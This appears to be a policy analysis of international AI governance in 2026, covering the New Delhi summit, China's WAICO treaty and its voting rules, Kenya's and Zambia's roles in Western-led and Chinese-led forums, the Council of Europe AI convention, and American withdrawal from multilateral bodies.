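Countries do not always take these steps in order. For instance, the AI summits hold no votes, but the host country can choose the themes and draft the declaration.

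### India's summit in New Delhi

India set the agenda in February 2026, when it hosted the first summit of the series in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). It chose seven themes, which it called chakras: skills, social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth. Safety, which had been the whole subject at Bletchley, fell mostly under one of the seven.

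India probably controlled the drafting too. The declaration opens with a Sanskrit motto and follows India's seven themes. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) reproduces a revised draft that EU governments received on 10 February. That draft is almost identical to the text countries endorsed at the summit nine days later. Other governments may have won changes to earlier drafts, but after 10 February negotiators did little more than correct the English.

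The final declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), lists at least one product for each theme. The products include a charter on access to basic AI resources, a collection of successful AI projects for other regions to copy, a shared library of safety tools and tests, a network of scientific institutions, and principles for retraining workers. Nearly all are explicitly voluntary, and in most cases the governments only "take note" of them, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging them without endorsing them. The declaration includes no funding or deadlines.

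Under a separate, more specific commitment at the summit, organizations and governments are to build datasets and tests for AI in under-represented languages and cultures, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. This matters most in countries where few people speak the languages that AI developers usually test, so it is a good example of a host from the Global South widening the agenda.

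Not everyone thinks the Global South led the summit. *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, published by India's World, counts it as part of a series driven by advanced economies and focused on safety standards. The summit's declaration does not focus on safety standards, but rich countries did use the summit for their own purposes. White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said there that "we want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack", meaning American technology from the chips upwards.

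India's influence is also distinct from that of developing countries in general. The declaration does not name the governments that wrote the charter or the other products, so it gives little indication of what smaller countries contributed. Hosts hold their power only briefly, and Switzerland has already chosen a different theme for 2027.

### Guests at the G7

The countries that France invited to the G7 summit at Évian in June 2026 had much less influence. Tanner and colleagues report that France involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt throughout the discussions. All except South Korea are usually considered developing countries. The invited countries had a useful chance to speak to the leaders of some of the world's richest countries, but the G7 leaders adopted the nine declarations themselves.

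Tanner and colleagues do not credit any guest with proposing an item or drafting a text. Besides child safety, the AI discussions centred on supply chains, sharing information about incidents, and infrastructure. These subjects affect Kenya and Egypt, but help for countries with little AI capacity was not a main topic. On this evidence, the guests reached only the first step.

### The Group of Friends

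At the UN, a "group of friends" is an informal set of countries that promote a common cause. China proposed the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building and co-chairs it with Zambia. Representatives of more than 80 other countries, including the United States, France and Britain, attended the first meeting, according to China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation*. Their attendance shows interest in the subject but doesn't show that they support China's position on it.

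Lingua Sinica's *China and Zambia Co-Host Inaugural Meeting of Group of Friends* dates the meeting to 3 December 2024. The UN General Assembly had adopted China's resolution on AI capacity-building that July, so the group took up a subject China had already put on the UN's agenda.

By May 2026 the group had held four open meetings and three workshops, with nearly 200 representatives taking part, according to China's UN ambassador, Fu (2026), in *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*. All three workshops took place in China. The group planned another for the end of that month, also in China, in Zhejiang province. It was for countries in Africa and the Asia-Pacific, with the UN's economic and social affairs department as a partner.

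Zambia does use its position to make its own case. At an event in New York that month, its ambassador, Chola Milambo, called for investment in local engineers, technicians and institutions, and for countries to approach AI according to their national priorities. China's vice minister of science and technology talked about uses of AI, such as secondary-school tutoring and medical diagnostic tools. *Zambia Reaffirms Commitment to Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at UN Event* (2026), from Zambia's Mission to the UN, reports both speeches.

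The two requests are compatible, but they lead to different kinds of capacity. A hospital can use a Chinese diagnostic tool without anyone in Zambia understanding how it works, while Zambian engineers could test that tool, adapt it or recommend a competitor's. Zambia and China organized the event with a Chinese scientific association. The event's theme, engineering skills, at least matches what Milambo asked for.

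As co-chair, Zambia can probably propose items and influence the group's texts. China seems to have more control over the practical programme because it hosts the workshops.

### WAICO's programme

WAICO goes further than the Group of Friends on the second step. All members will sit on its Council, where decisions normally require consensus, and most of the founders are developing countries. Magliveras (2026), a law professor who analysed the founding agreement, notes that the Council will elect its chair "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". The Council can set up subsidiary bodies, which could let members pursue subjects China did not choose. It will also approve new members, though the agreement sets no political or other criteria for them.

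A country must ratify the agreement before it can use these powers. China was the first to ratify, in November 2026, so most founding members cannot vote yet.

China was much more dominant in the earlier work of proposing and designing the organization. Magliveras calls WAICO a project "devised and so far executed by one state". SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) identifies three priorities: building capacity, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work. The Council did not choose these priorities, but it can decide how to pursue them.

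Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize were sceptical, describing WAICO as mostly an exercise in appearances, with few African participants. The second complaint is wrong, since ten of the first 29 signatories were African. (SESEC's list identifies one of them as Congo-Brazzaville, which makes it less likely that the Congolese signatory was the neighbouring Democratic Republic.)

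WAICO's funding rules offer members some protection. Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, and the Council may take their wealth into account. WAICO can also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, but only if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organization's purposes.

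The Council has no such control over what China offers separately. Xi Jinping announced the main offers the day after the signing, before the Council existed, and said that "China will provide" them. *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (Xi, 2026) offers 5,000 training places over five years, or 1,000 a year. If China divided them equally among 130 developing countries, each would get about eight a year.

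Xi also promised AI application centres with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS. He did not say who would choose the centres' projects or appoint their directors.

China already has some experience with such centres. Arindrajit Basu's *China's Pivot on Global AI* (2026) mentions one for BRICS, which opened in Shanghai in January 2025, and another with Laos. Basu expects China to use WAICO to expand this network. In the Central European Institute of Asian Studies' *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), institute researcher Veronika Blablová similarly sees WAICO as mostly a framework for AI projects that China already runs with individual countries.

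If they are right, the members' votes may matter less than they appear to. A country could vote on WAICO's policies in the Council and still negotiate alone with China over the training and technology it receives. The choice of staff will also be important, because a secretariat made up mainly of Chinese officials would strongly influence which projects reached the Council. According to SESEC, WAICO was still settling its leadership in August.

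### Kenya and Zambia compared

Kenya has joined more Western-led forums than most African countries, while Zambia has an unusually senior position in a Chinese-led one.

| Step | Kenya in Western-led forums | Zambia in Chinese-led forums |
|---|---|---|
| Being invited | Bletchley, the network of AI safety institutes, G7 at Évian | Co-chair of the Group of Friends; WAICO founder |
| Having a vote | None at the G7; a member's say in the network | A Council vote in WAICO once it ratifies |
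| Proposing items | Possible in the network; no known example at the G7 | Likely as co-chair; possible in WAICO |
| Drafting text | No known example | Likely as co-chair; no known example in WAICO |
| Controlling money or staff | No known example | A share in Council decisions, but not over China's own offers |

Zambia has more influence over the agenda than Kenya, although part of its advantage has yet to be put into practice. Kenya is a guest at the most powerful Western-led forum, while Zambia co-chairs a less powerful forum.

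Kenya's best-documented success came at the UN. Orwongo (2026), in *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules*, reports that in December 2025 Kenya led countries in the UN Environment Assembly to adopt the first global resolution on AI and environmental sustainability. Kenya put a new subject on the agenda but did not control the result. Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates forced the removal of references to AI's use of water and energy from Kenya's text. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are often placed in the Global South themselves.

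Zambia and Sweden led the final negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, with Milambo as one of the two ambassadors in charge. Orwongo credits Kenya, rather than Zambia, with leading the negotiations alongside Sweden. Kenya and Zambia have thus had a clearer role in drafting at the UN than in any forum led by China or the West.

Kenya and Zambia both work with both sides. Kenya signed the WAICO agreement, and NE Herald's *AI Alliance Unveiled* reports that it also signed a letter of intent with India and Italy during the New Delhi summit. Under Zambia's agreement with the Chinese company Huawei on a national AI data centre, Huawei will train 5,000 Zambian technology professionals by 2028, according to iAfrica. Xi promised to train the same number of people from the entire developing world. Zambia's government also works on digital services with the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the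 Tony Blair Institute, a London-based organization founded by the former British prime minister, according to UNDP.

### What governments told the UN

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 gave developing countries a larger forum. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired it after six months of consultations. Governments were the only group in those consultations to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety. Tanner and colleagues add that transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

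The ranking is good evidence that China offers something governments want, but it does not show that developing countries care little about safety. A government can rank safety second and still consider it urgent. The reported result also combines rich and poor governments, so it does not isolate the views of the Global South. The submissions are not a representative poll, and a health ministry, a foreign ministry and the public in the same country might each have chosen differently.

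A government can support capacity-building without supporting WAICO. It might want computers from China, university places in France and advice from the UN. China had promoted capacity-building at the UN for two years before the dialogue, so it may have influenced the ranking as well as responded to it.

Several participants in the discussion summarized by Tanner and colleagues thought the dialogue had gone reasonably well, and more than one called it the first real opportunity for Global South governments to influence AI governance. Others found the talks too abstract. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, so these governments have little time to gain lasting influence through it.

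### A voice or a ready-made programme

Those who think China gives developing countries a voice can point to WAICO's Council and to the weakness of the alternatives. Kendra Schaefer, writing for DigiChina, says China is betting on countries that cannot afford the best American models and are wary of taking rules from institutions they did not build. She considers the offer more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts to found technology organizations, but wants to see a broader range of members before calling it a success.

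The opposing argument is that China designed the programme and will benefit from it whatever the Council decides. Arindrajit Basu warns that Beijing would probably keep control over the technology it shares. A Chinese language model might, for example, censor material about the right to protest even when a foreign government runs it. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, writing for CEIAS, argues that institutions gain influence by training officials and building networks, which gradually changes what people accept as good practice. If he is right, China could gain more influence from seminars in Zhejiang than from votes in Shanghai.

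Basu's warning applies less strongly to open-weight models, which users can modify, as the economist Alicia García Herrero notes in the same CEIAS discussion. A country with enough skilled engineers could try to retrain a model that avoids political subjects, but others would have to accept the model largely as it came. This is another reason to take Milambo's request for local engineers seriously.

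So far, there is more evidence that China designed the programme than that members have a voice in it. China proposed WAICO, obtained the headquarters and announced the first practical offers itself. The argument that members have a voice rests mostly on powers they have not yet used. It would be much more convincing if the Council rejected a Chinese proposal or funded a project that China had not suggested.

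Western offers do no better on the same test. The US State Department controls the funding for Pax Silica, whose first project would help speed up shipments of chips and critical minerals through Panama's ports. The department presented the design at the June summit where Panama joined, so Panama may have had little part in setting the initiative's priorities. Several participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarized wondered what Pax Silica had to offer.

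Italy's agreement with India and Kenya looks somewhat more equal, because ministers from all three countries took part and the agreement builds on an AI forum in Nairobi. But it also follows the Mattei Plan, an Italian government programme for relations with Africa.

Any country that relies on foreign AI also risks losing access to it. Tanner and colleagues report that many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance after Washington briefly restricted Anthropic's models in June. Rebecca Arcesati, also writing for DigiChina, mentions media reports that China may restrict foreign access to its open-source models. If it did, countries could keep the models they had already downloaded but might not get newer ones.

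Many governments limit these risks by dealing with several powers. At least 19 of WAICO's founding members also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. India stayed out of WAICO and sent only a mid-ranking delegation to the Shanghai conference, but India's World reports that some Indian start-ups begin with American models and then switch to cheaper Chinese ones. A government with a real alternative can ask for better terms, such as training for its engineers, even in a forum where it has no vote.

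## Legal form and institutional machinery

A treaty guarantees each member of WAICO a vote, whereas a country that attends one AI summit has no guarantee that the next host will invite it. WAICO is not necessarily the stronger institution, however, because some voluntary schemes require much more of their participants than some treaties do.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, gave political scientists a standard way to describe how legal an international arrangement is. They break legalization into three parts:

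- *Obligation* is how far the rules legally bind those who accept them.
- *Precision* is how clearly the rules define the conduct they require, allow or forbid.
- *Delegation* is how much authority the parties give to someone else, such as a court or a secretariat, to interpret the rules, settle disputes or make new rules.

A legally binding treaty can demand less than a voluntary code, and compliance with it can be harder to check. A treaty might oblige its members to "take appropriate measures to promote safe AI", but almost any measure would do, and without a court each government would judge its own compliance. Under a voluntary code, companies might agree to publish the results of certain tests before every release. A company could ignore the code without breaking the law, but if it signed up, anyone could check whether it had published the results.

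The main AI instruments vary in the same way. The ratings here are rough judgements.

| Instrument | Obligation | Precision about AI | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declarations | Political only | Low | None |
| OECD Recommendation | Political, with an expectation of effort | Moderate | An OECD committee monitors progress |
| Hiroshima code and reports | Voluntary for developers | Moderate | The OECD publishes companies' answers |
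| Council of Europe convention | Binding once in force | Low to moderate | A conference of members can make recommendations |
| WAICO agreement | Binding once in force | Very low | A secretariat carries out members' decisions |

### Declarations and recommendations

Summit declarations have the least legal force of these instruments. Governments endorse them without parliamentary approval, and no outside body checks whether they follow through. Useful work can still result if a government volunteers to do it, as Britain did with the scientific report on AI safety. That work depends on the government's continued interest, because the declaration gives nobody a right to demand it.

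The OECD's AI principles have a slightly firmer basis. They are a recommendation, which, unlike an OECD decision, does not bind members under the organization's founding treaty. But the OECD expects governments that adhere to a recommendation to do their best to carry it out. One of its committees monitors their progress and reports to the organization's governing council.

This is a mild form of delegation, because OECD staff can compare governments and embarrass those that lag behind but cannot punish them. The advantage over a summit is that the staff remain in place from year to year.

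### How companies report under the Hiroshima Process

The Hiroshima code is unusual because the G7 governments addressed it to developers and took on few duties themselves. Its eleven actions were only requests until February 2025, when the OECD launched a framework for companies to report regularly on how they were acting on them.

Participating companies answer a standard questionnaire on topics that include how they identify and manage risks, secure their systems, deal with incidents and help people recognize AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers online. Its review of the first round, in September 2025, covered 20 organizations, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

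A standard questionnaire makes companies easier to compare and vague answers easier to spot. Under the Seoul commitments, each company writes its safety framework in its own way, so a reader may have to search a long document to find out whether it covers a subject.

However, the framework has no pass mark and no independent audit. A company could report properly by honestly describing poor safety practices. A company that exaggerated might face penalties under consumer or securities law in some countries, but not under the code. Twenty organizations is also a small group, even if it includes several of the most important developers.

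The G7 has no secretariat of its own, so its Hiroshima Process framework relies on the OECD's. This probably helps the framework survive changes in political support. For instance, the G7 updated it in May 2026, although G7 leaders left the Hiroshima Process out of their Évian declarations a month later.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The most legally ambitious text on the Western-led side is a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The full wording also appears in the Council of the European Union's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024). (Despite the similar names, the two Councils are separate bodies.)

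The convention binds states, not companies. Each member must "adopt or maintain" measures to make sure AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Because of the word "maintain", a country that considers its existing laws good enough need not pass new ones.

How much the convention requires depends heavily on who is using the AI. If a city's police force uses it to identify suspects, the convention applies in full, and it also applies to a private contractor acting for the police. If a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan, the country can either apply the convention's main principles and obligations to private companies or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice but may change the declaration at any time. Two countries could therefore treat the same bank differently and both comply.

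The convention does not cover national defence. States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A dangerous model that a company keeps in its laboratory would therefore mostly fall outside the convention.

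The convention is stricter about what happens after harm occurs. Where an AI system could significantly affect human rights, members must take measures to ensure that relevant information about it is documented. People affected by a decision should get enough of that information to contest it, and they need an effective way to complain to the authorities. The convention is much less strict about prohibitions. Members must assess whether some uses call for a moratorium or ban, but a government that makes this assessment and bans nothing has complied.

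Enforcement is light too. Each member reports on its activities within two years of joining and periodically after that. A Conference of the Parties, made up of the members, can discuss problems, make recommendations on interpretation and help settle disputes amicably, but it cannot impose fines. It can restrict the participation of a country that has left the Council of Europe because of serious violations of human rights or the rule of law. Russia's expulsion in 2022 is an obvious precedent for this clause.

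The Council of Europe's AI convention had no legal effect by August 2026. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and Magliveras found that no state had ratified it. Fewer than half of the eligible states had signed. The European Commission proposed in June 2025 that the EU become a party (*ANNEXES to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025).

Signing the convention did not prevent a country from joining WAICO. Georgia signed both treaties.

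### The WAICO agreement

The WAICO agreement deals mainly with how to run an organization. Magliveras's analysis covers these main articles:

| Article | Subject | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Purposes | Make human-centred AI available to all; expand cooperation; narrow the gap in access; address risks together |
| 3 | Functions | Match countries' needs with suppliers; build capacity; coordinate strategies, rules and standards; support research and open-source AI; promote convergence with the UN's work |
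| 5 | Organs | A Council and a Secretariat |
| 6 | Council | Takes the decisions and elects a chair at its annual plenary |
| 7 | Voting | Two-thirds quorum; consensus, with a two-thirds vote if that fails |
| 9 | Funding | Members' contributions, outside contributions and revenue from projects |
| 10 | Membership | Open to all states, with the Council approving applications |
| 15 | Entry into force | Three ratifications |
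| 17 | Withdrawal | Written notice of at least a year |

Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI. It also says that one of WAICO's functions is to "align and coordinate" members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Of the article's phrases, this one has the most potential to lead to rules, but a government could read it either as a call to exchange information or as a first step toward common rules.

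The Secretariat carries out the Council's decisions. According to SESEC, the Council may create subsidiary bodies and working groups, and may admit non-member states and intergovernmental organizations as observers. SESEC does not mention observer status for companies or civil society groups. If the agreement has no such provision, they would have to participate in another way, perhaps through a working group. Such an omission would fit China's usual preference for a state-led process.

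The funding article gives WAICO several sources of money. Members' contributions will be based on the Universal Postal Union's scale, which has ten classes plus one more for the least developed countries. This should keep contributions low for a country like Lesotho. WAICO can also earn revenue from "cooperative projects", which Magliveras takes to mean paid services for members or others.

That last source could create a conflict of interest. WAICO is supposed to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and China will probably be its largest supplier. If WAICO earns money from the resulting projects, its staff may be reluctant to tell a ministry that it doesn't need to buy anything. The agreement forbids outside contributions that distort WAICO's purposes, but the financial rules will have to determine how far similar protection applies to WAICO's own earnings.

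A member must give at least a year's notice to leave and still owes the contributions it has already incurred. This commitment is modest, but it is more than any summit participant has accepted.

### What the voting rules mean in practice

Article 7 requires at least two-thirds of members to be present for a decision. Members should try to reach consensus, but if "every effort" fails, a proposal passes with the support of two-thirds of those present and voting.

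With 29 members, the two-thirds quorum is 20 (19.3 rounded up). If all 20 voted, a proposal would need 14 votes to pass (13.3 rounded up). Magliveras gives 13, apparently by rounding down. With all 38 founding members, the quorum would be 26, and a proposal would need 18 votes if only a quorum attended. Fewer than half of the members could thus make a decision for the whole organization if consensus failed and many others stayed away.

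These rules do not give China a veto. If all 38 members attended and voted, a proposal would need 26 votes, so any 13 members could block it. The 13 African countries among the known signatories could in principle stop a Chinese proposal by voting together, although those that depend on Chinese training or equipment may hesitate. Votes would also be rare if members took the duty to seek consensus seriously.

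### China's ratification and the missing third country

Most founding members must ratify the agreement as well as sign it. Signing shows that a government supports the treaty, and ratifying binds the country to it once it enters into force. Under Article 15, three ratifications are enough to start WAICO.

China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Russia followed on 18 November. The Russian state news site Vesti (2026) reported that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had signed a decree accepting the agreement and that the foreign ministry would notify China's government.

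"Acceptance" normally has the same international effect as ratification, but lets a government join without the full domestic procedure. WAICO needs one more country if Russia's acceptance counts under Article 15, and two if it does not.

The low threshold lets WAICO start quickly, but Magliveras worries that it could have only three members. Its quorum would then be two, and Magliveras suggests that one vote in favour could pass a decision. However, a two-thirds majority of two votes requires both, so both members would have to agree unless one abstained and the rules did not count abstentions as votes. The larger concern remains that China and Russia could hold a valid meeting and make decisions without the third member.

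The agreement leaves many details to the Council, including its rules of procedure, its financial regulations and the scale of contributions. If a government takes two years to ratify, a handful of others may already have settled these questions, and changing their decisions would require consensus or a two-thirds vote. Countries such as Brazil and Kenya therefore have a good reason to ratify early if they want WAICO to be more than a Chinese project.

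### Scoring the machinery again

In their June 2026 draft, Guey and colleagues gave WAICO one point out of five for its institutional machinery. They scored each arrangement on whether it had a public charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. WAICO tied for last with China's 2023 Initiative and a BRICS statement. They observed that WAICO had only a name, a host city and a statement of purpose, and that nobody had settled who would fund it or make its decisions.

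The score was fair at the time, because governments had not yet signed an agreement. The July text answers both questions, at least in outline, so WAICO now needs a new score. The table separates what the agreement provides for from what was known to be operating in early December 2026. It also treats the AI summits as one series and counts the OECD's help toward the Hiroshima Process's score.

| Feature | WAICO on paper | WAICO in operation | Summit series | Hiroshima Process |
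|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public charter | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Secretariat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Budget | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Voting rules | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defined membership | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

WAICO gets full marks on paper, though a stricter reader would give it four, withholding the point for a budget. The agreement specifies where money will come from, but the Council has not adopted a budget. WAICO gets zeros for operation because ratification is missing. It has a signed charter and a list of founding members, but the charter isn't known to be in force, and the Council cannot meet formally until it is.

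The summit series scores zero because it has no founding document, permanent staff, common budget or voting rules, and each host chooses its own guests. Guey and colleagues gave the Bletchley and Seoul summits two points each. Their table shows only the totals, but a declaration and a list of participants would account for two points. That score is reasonable for a single meeting but not for the series, because the Bletchley Declaration created no rules for Seoul or New Delhi.

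The Hiroshima Process keeps the three points it received in June. Its principles and code serve as a charter, and the G7 countries and the EU are clearly its core members. The point for a secretariat is debatable, since the staff belong to the OECD. The G7 decides by consensus out of habit and has no written voting rules.

WAICO is therefore more institutionalized on paper than either of these Western-led forums, but in practice the Western-led side is well ahead, mainly because of the OECD, whose AI principles scored four in the June study. The OECD had a headquarters, a budget and experienced staff long before it took up AI, and both GPAI and the Hiroshima Process now depend on them. China has had to build an organization from scratch because it had no existing one it could use in the same way.

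An institution can score high without having much power. In June, only the EU's AI Act had full marks, and WAICO's score on paper now equals it. Yet EU law allows fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for using AI in prohibited ways, while WAICO has no known power to fine anyone. The summit series scores zero but has still produced company commitments, a scientific report and a meeting nearly every year.

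### An organization without rules on AI?

Critics can fairly object that the WAICO treaty covers meetings, money and membership but contains no substantive rules on AI. Magliveras's account of the agreement includes no duty to test models, protect privacy or prevent discrimination. Members' clearest duties are to pay their contributions and give notice before leaving. China has presented these limited obligations as an attraction. The state broadcaster CCTV (2026) said membership would not place unnecessary constraints on a country's AI development or affect its cooperation with others.

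The objection is right about the text. It also undermines any claim that 38 governments accepted Chinese rules on AI by signing, since the agreement contains hardly any. But it is a weaker criticism of WAICO itself, because much of its planned work does not require rules. With staff and money, WAICO can train officials, arrange joint research and match a hospital with a supplier. The test of that work is whether the training is good and the equipment suits the hospital.

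An organization can also develop rules after it is founded. The constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO) contains no rules on cigarette advertising, but WHO members adopted a tobacco treaty in 2003, more than half a century after the organization was founded. Magliveras thinks WAICO might eventually produce binding principles or guidelines without another treaty. This is possible but goes well beyond what the agreement clearly provides. The WHO's constitution expressly lets its assembly adopt treaties and certain regulations, whereas WAICO's known mandate is to "align and coordinate".

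Voluntary standards seem more likely. If WAICO recommended a technical standard and its members used it when buying AI systems, companies would have a commercial reason to follow it. A standard based on Chinese products would help Chinese suppliers, even if no government had a legal duty to adopt it. Eighteen members could approve such a standard at a meeting with the minimum required attendance, so WAICO might recommend it without most members having voted for it.

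## American withdrawal and China's claim to champion multilateralism

China set up WAICO while the United States was pulling back from many international bodies, and commentators often connect the two. "Withdrawal" covers several kinds of conduct that affect a forum differently. A government that leaves a forum stops funding it and gives up its vote, while one that stays but refuses to sign a text can still sign the next one. A government can also send a more junior official, who usually has less authority to negotiate, or build an alternative and put its effort there. The United States has done all four since January 2025, but it has also stayed in some forums and signed some texts.

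| Conduct | American examples since January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Leaving | Order to leave 66 organizations, January 2026 |
| Staying without signing | Paris summit, February 2025 |
| Lowering the level of representation | President absent from the leaders' meeting at the 2025 APEC summit; an adviser at the UN dialogue, July 2026 |
| Building an alternative | Pax Silica, December 2025; AI Opportunity Partnership, June 2026 |
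| None of these | Endorsement of the New Delhi Declaration, February 2026; continued membership of the OECD and G7 |

### Two refusals in Paris

The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris statement, but apparently for opposite reasons. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports a British government spokesperson's complaint that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided harder questions about national security. Britain did sign other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. Five months later a minister, Twycross (2025), repeated the explanation almost word for word to a member of the House of Lords. She added that any British AI law must fit within a broader global approach to AI security.

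Britain's official reason for refusing to sign was that the statement did not do enough. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was hard to find anything in the text that the government would disagree with. Downing Street denied following the United States, but one British trade body welcomed the refusal partly because it preserved opportunities to work with American partners. The official reason is still plausible, because a few days later the government renamed its AI safety institute to emphasize security.

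Washington declined to explain its refusal, according to the Law Gazette. The best guide to its reasons is the vice president's summit speech, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*. Vance (2025) argued that heavy regulation would protect established companies and could kill the industry as it was taking off. He also objected to European rules on online content and data protection, which he said imposed large costs on American companies. He warned that countries buying cheap technology from authoritarian states risked "chaining" themselves to a master, DW reported.

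Vance wanted "international regulatory regimes" that would encourage AI rather than strangle it, and he said America wanted to work with everyone in the room. By the autumn his government was taking a harder line.

### From better rules to no global rules

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), released in July, sets out US policy towards international forums. It lists the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and the International Telecommunication Union among the bodies that have proposed frameworks or strategies for AI. It says that too many of these efforts have favoured burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or have been influenced by Chinese companies seeking to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

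The proposed remedy was to use America's position in these bodies to promote innovation and American values and to "counter authoritarian influence", which requires American diplomats to attend the meetings. Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* notes that this aim is in tension with the administration's general hostility to international bodies. Arindrajit Basu adds that the State Department's cyber diplomacy lost staff and money, and that civil society groups the department had funded to counter China in multilateral organizations were also struggling. This suggests that the government was weakening the diplomats and groups it needed to carry out its plan.

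In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to impose global governance on AI, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), prepared for a General Assembly committee in October, called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive" and said that AI governance must respect national sovereignty.

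China uses the same word for a different purpose. Washington was mainly defending its freedom to set its own AI policy, while Beijing has been more concerned about foreign interference in domestic politics. Either argument can help a government resist outside scrutiny.

### The exits of January 2026

On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered American agencies to withdraw from 35 organizations outside the UN and 31 within it. The full list is in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). It includes the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries improve their cybersecurity.

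The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) gives national sovereignty and cost as the main reasons for leaving 66 bodies. The administration said that many of them promoted "global governance" or ideological programmes, and that taxpayers had received little in return for billions of dollars.

The list included none of the main AI forums, so the United States stayed in the OECD, GPAI, the G7 and the International Telecommunication Union. For UN bodies, the order meant ending participation or funding as far as the law allowed, so the country also remained a UN member.

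Some of the exits still affect AI diplomacy. The list includes the UN's economic and social affairs department, which China named as a partner for its capacity-building workshop in Zhejiang a few months later. It also includes the UN trade and development agency, which helps organize an annual UN forum on the information society. American officials who stop working with these bodies will have less influence over the practical help that many governments want.

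Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) calls the symbolism of the American withdrawal obvious but its practical effect harder to measure, because the administration had already been disengaging from some of the bodies. The clearest loss is to the promotion of human rights online, of which the United States had been an important sponsor.

### New Delhi and Geneva

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Kratsios repeated that the US government totally rejected global governance of AI, and he accused the UN's coming dialogue of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear" (Kratsios 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). Yet Nolan reports that the United States endorsed the summit's declaration, as did China.

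Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that 86 countries and two international organizations backed the declaration. It was easy to sign because it was not binding, but neither was the Paris statement, so that cannot explain why Washington signed the declaration after refusing to sign the Paris statement.

The subject matter probably made more difference. The Paris statement emphasised sustainability and inclusion, and Kratsios described climate and equity as "ideological, risk-focused obsessions". India's summit also covered social inclusion and energy, but gave much more attention to growth and adoption. The host may have mattered too, since Washington was trying to sell American AI to India.

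The United States sent a much less senior representative to the UN dialogue in Geneva that July. The vice president had spoken in Paris, and Kratsios had led the delegation in New Delhi. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, spoke in Geneva, according to Tanner and colleagues. The EU also sent an official, director-general Roberto Viola, rather than a politician, so the American choice was not necessarily a snub. The United States still took part in a process that Kratsios had criticized five months earlier.

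### What Washington built

Pax Silica, the main American alternative, began in December 2025 with a short declaration. Ten partners joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the EU, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. That brought the number of signatories to 24. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate joint statement, and more than a dozen other countries took part as affiliates.

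The *Pax Silica Declaration* covers the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and models. Signatories say they will seek reliable suppliers, reduce "excessive dependencies", strengthen their investment security and work together against dumping and excess production. They also support cooperating to enforce their own rules on sensitive technology. In return, they will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology.

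The declaration does not name China, but Western governments often complain about Chinese overcapacity and dumping. If a Chinese company tried to buy a Dutch chip-equipment supplier, for example, the declaration would encourage the Dutch government to examine the bid carefully but could not force the government to block the sale.

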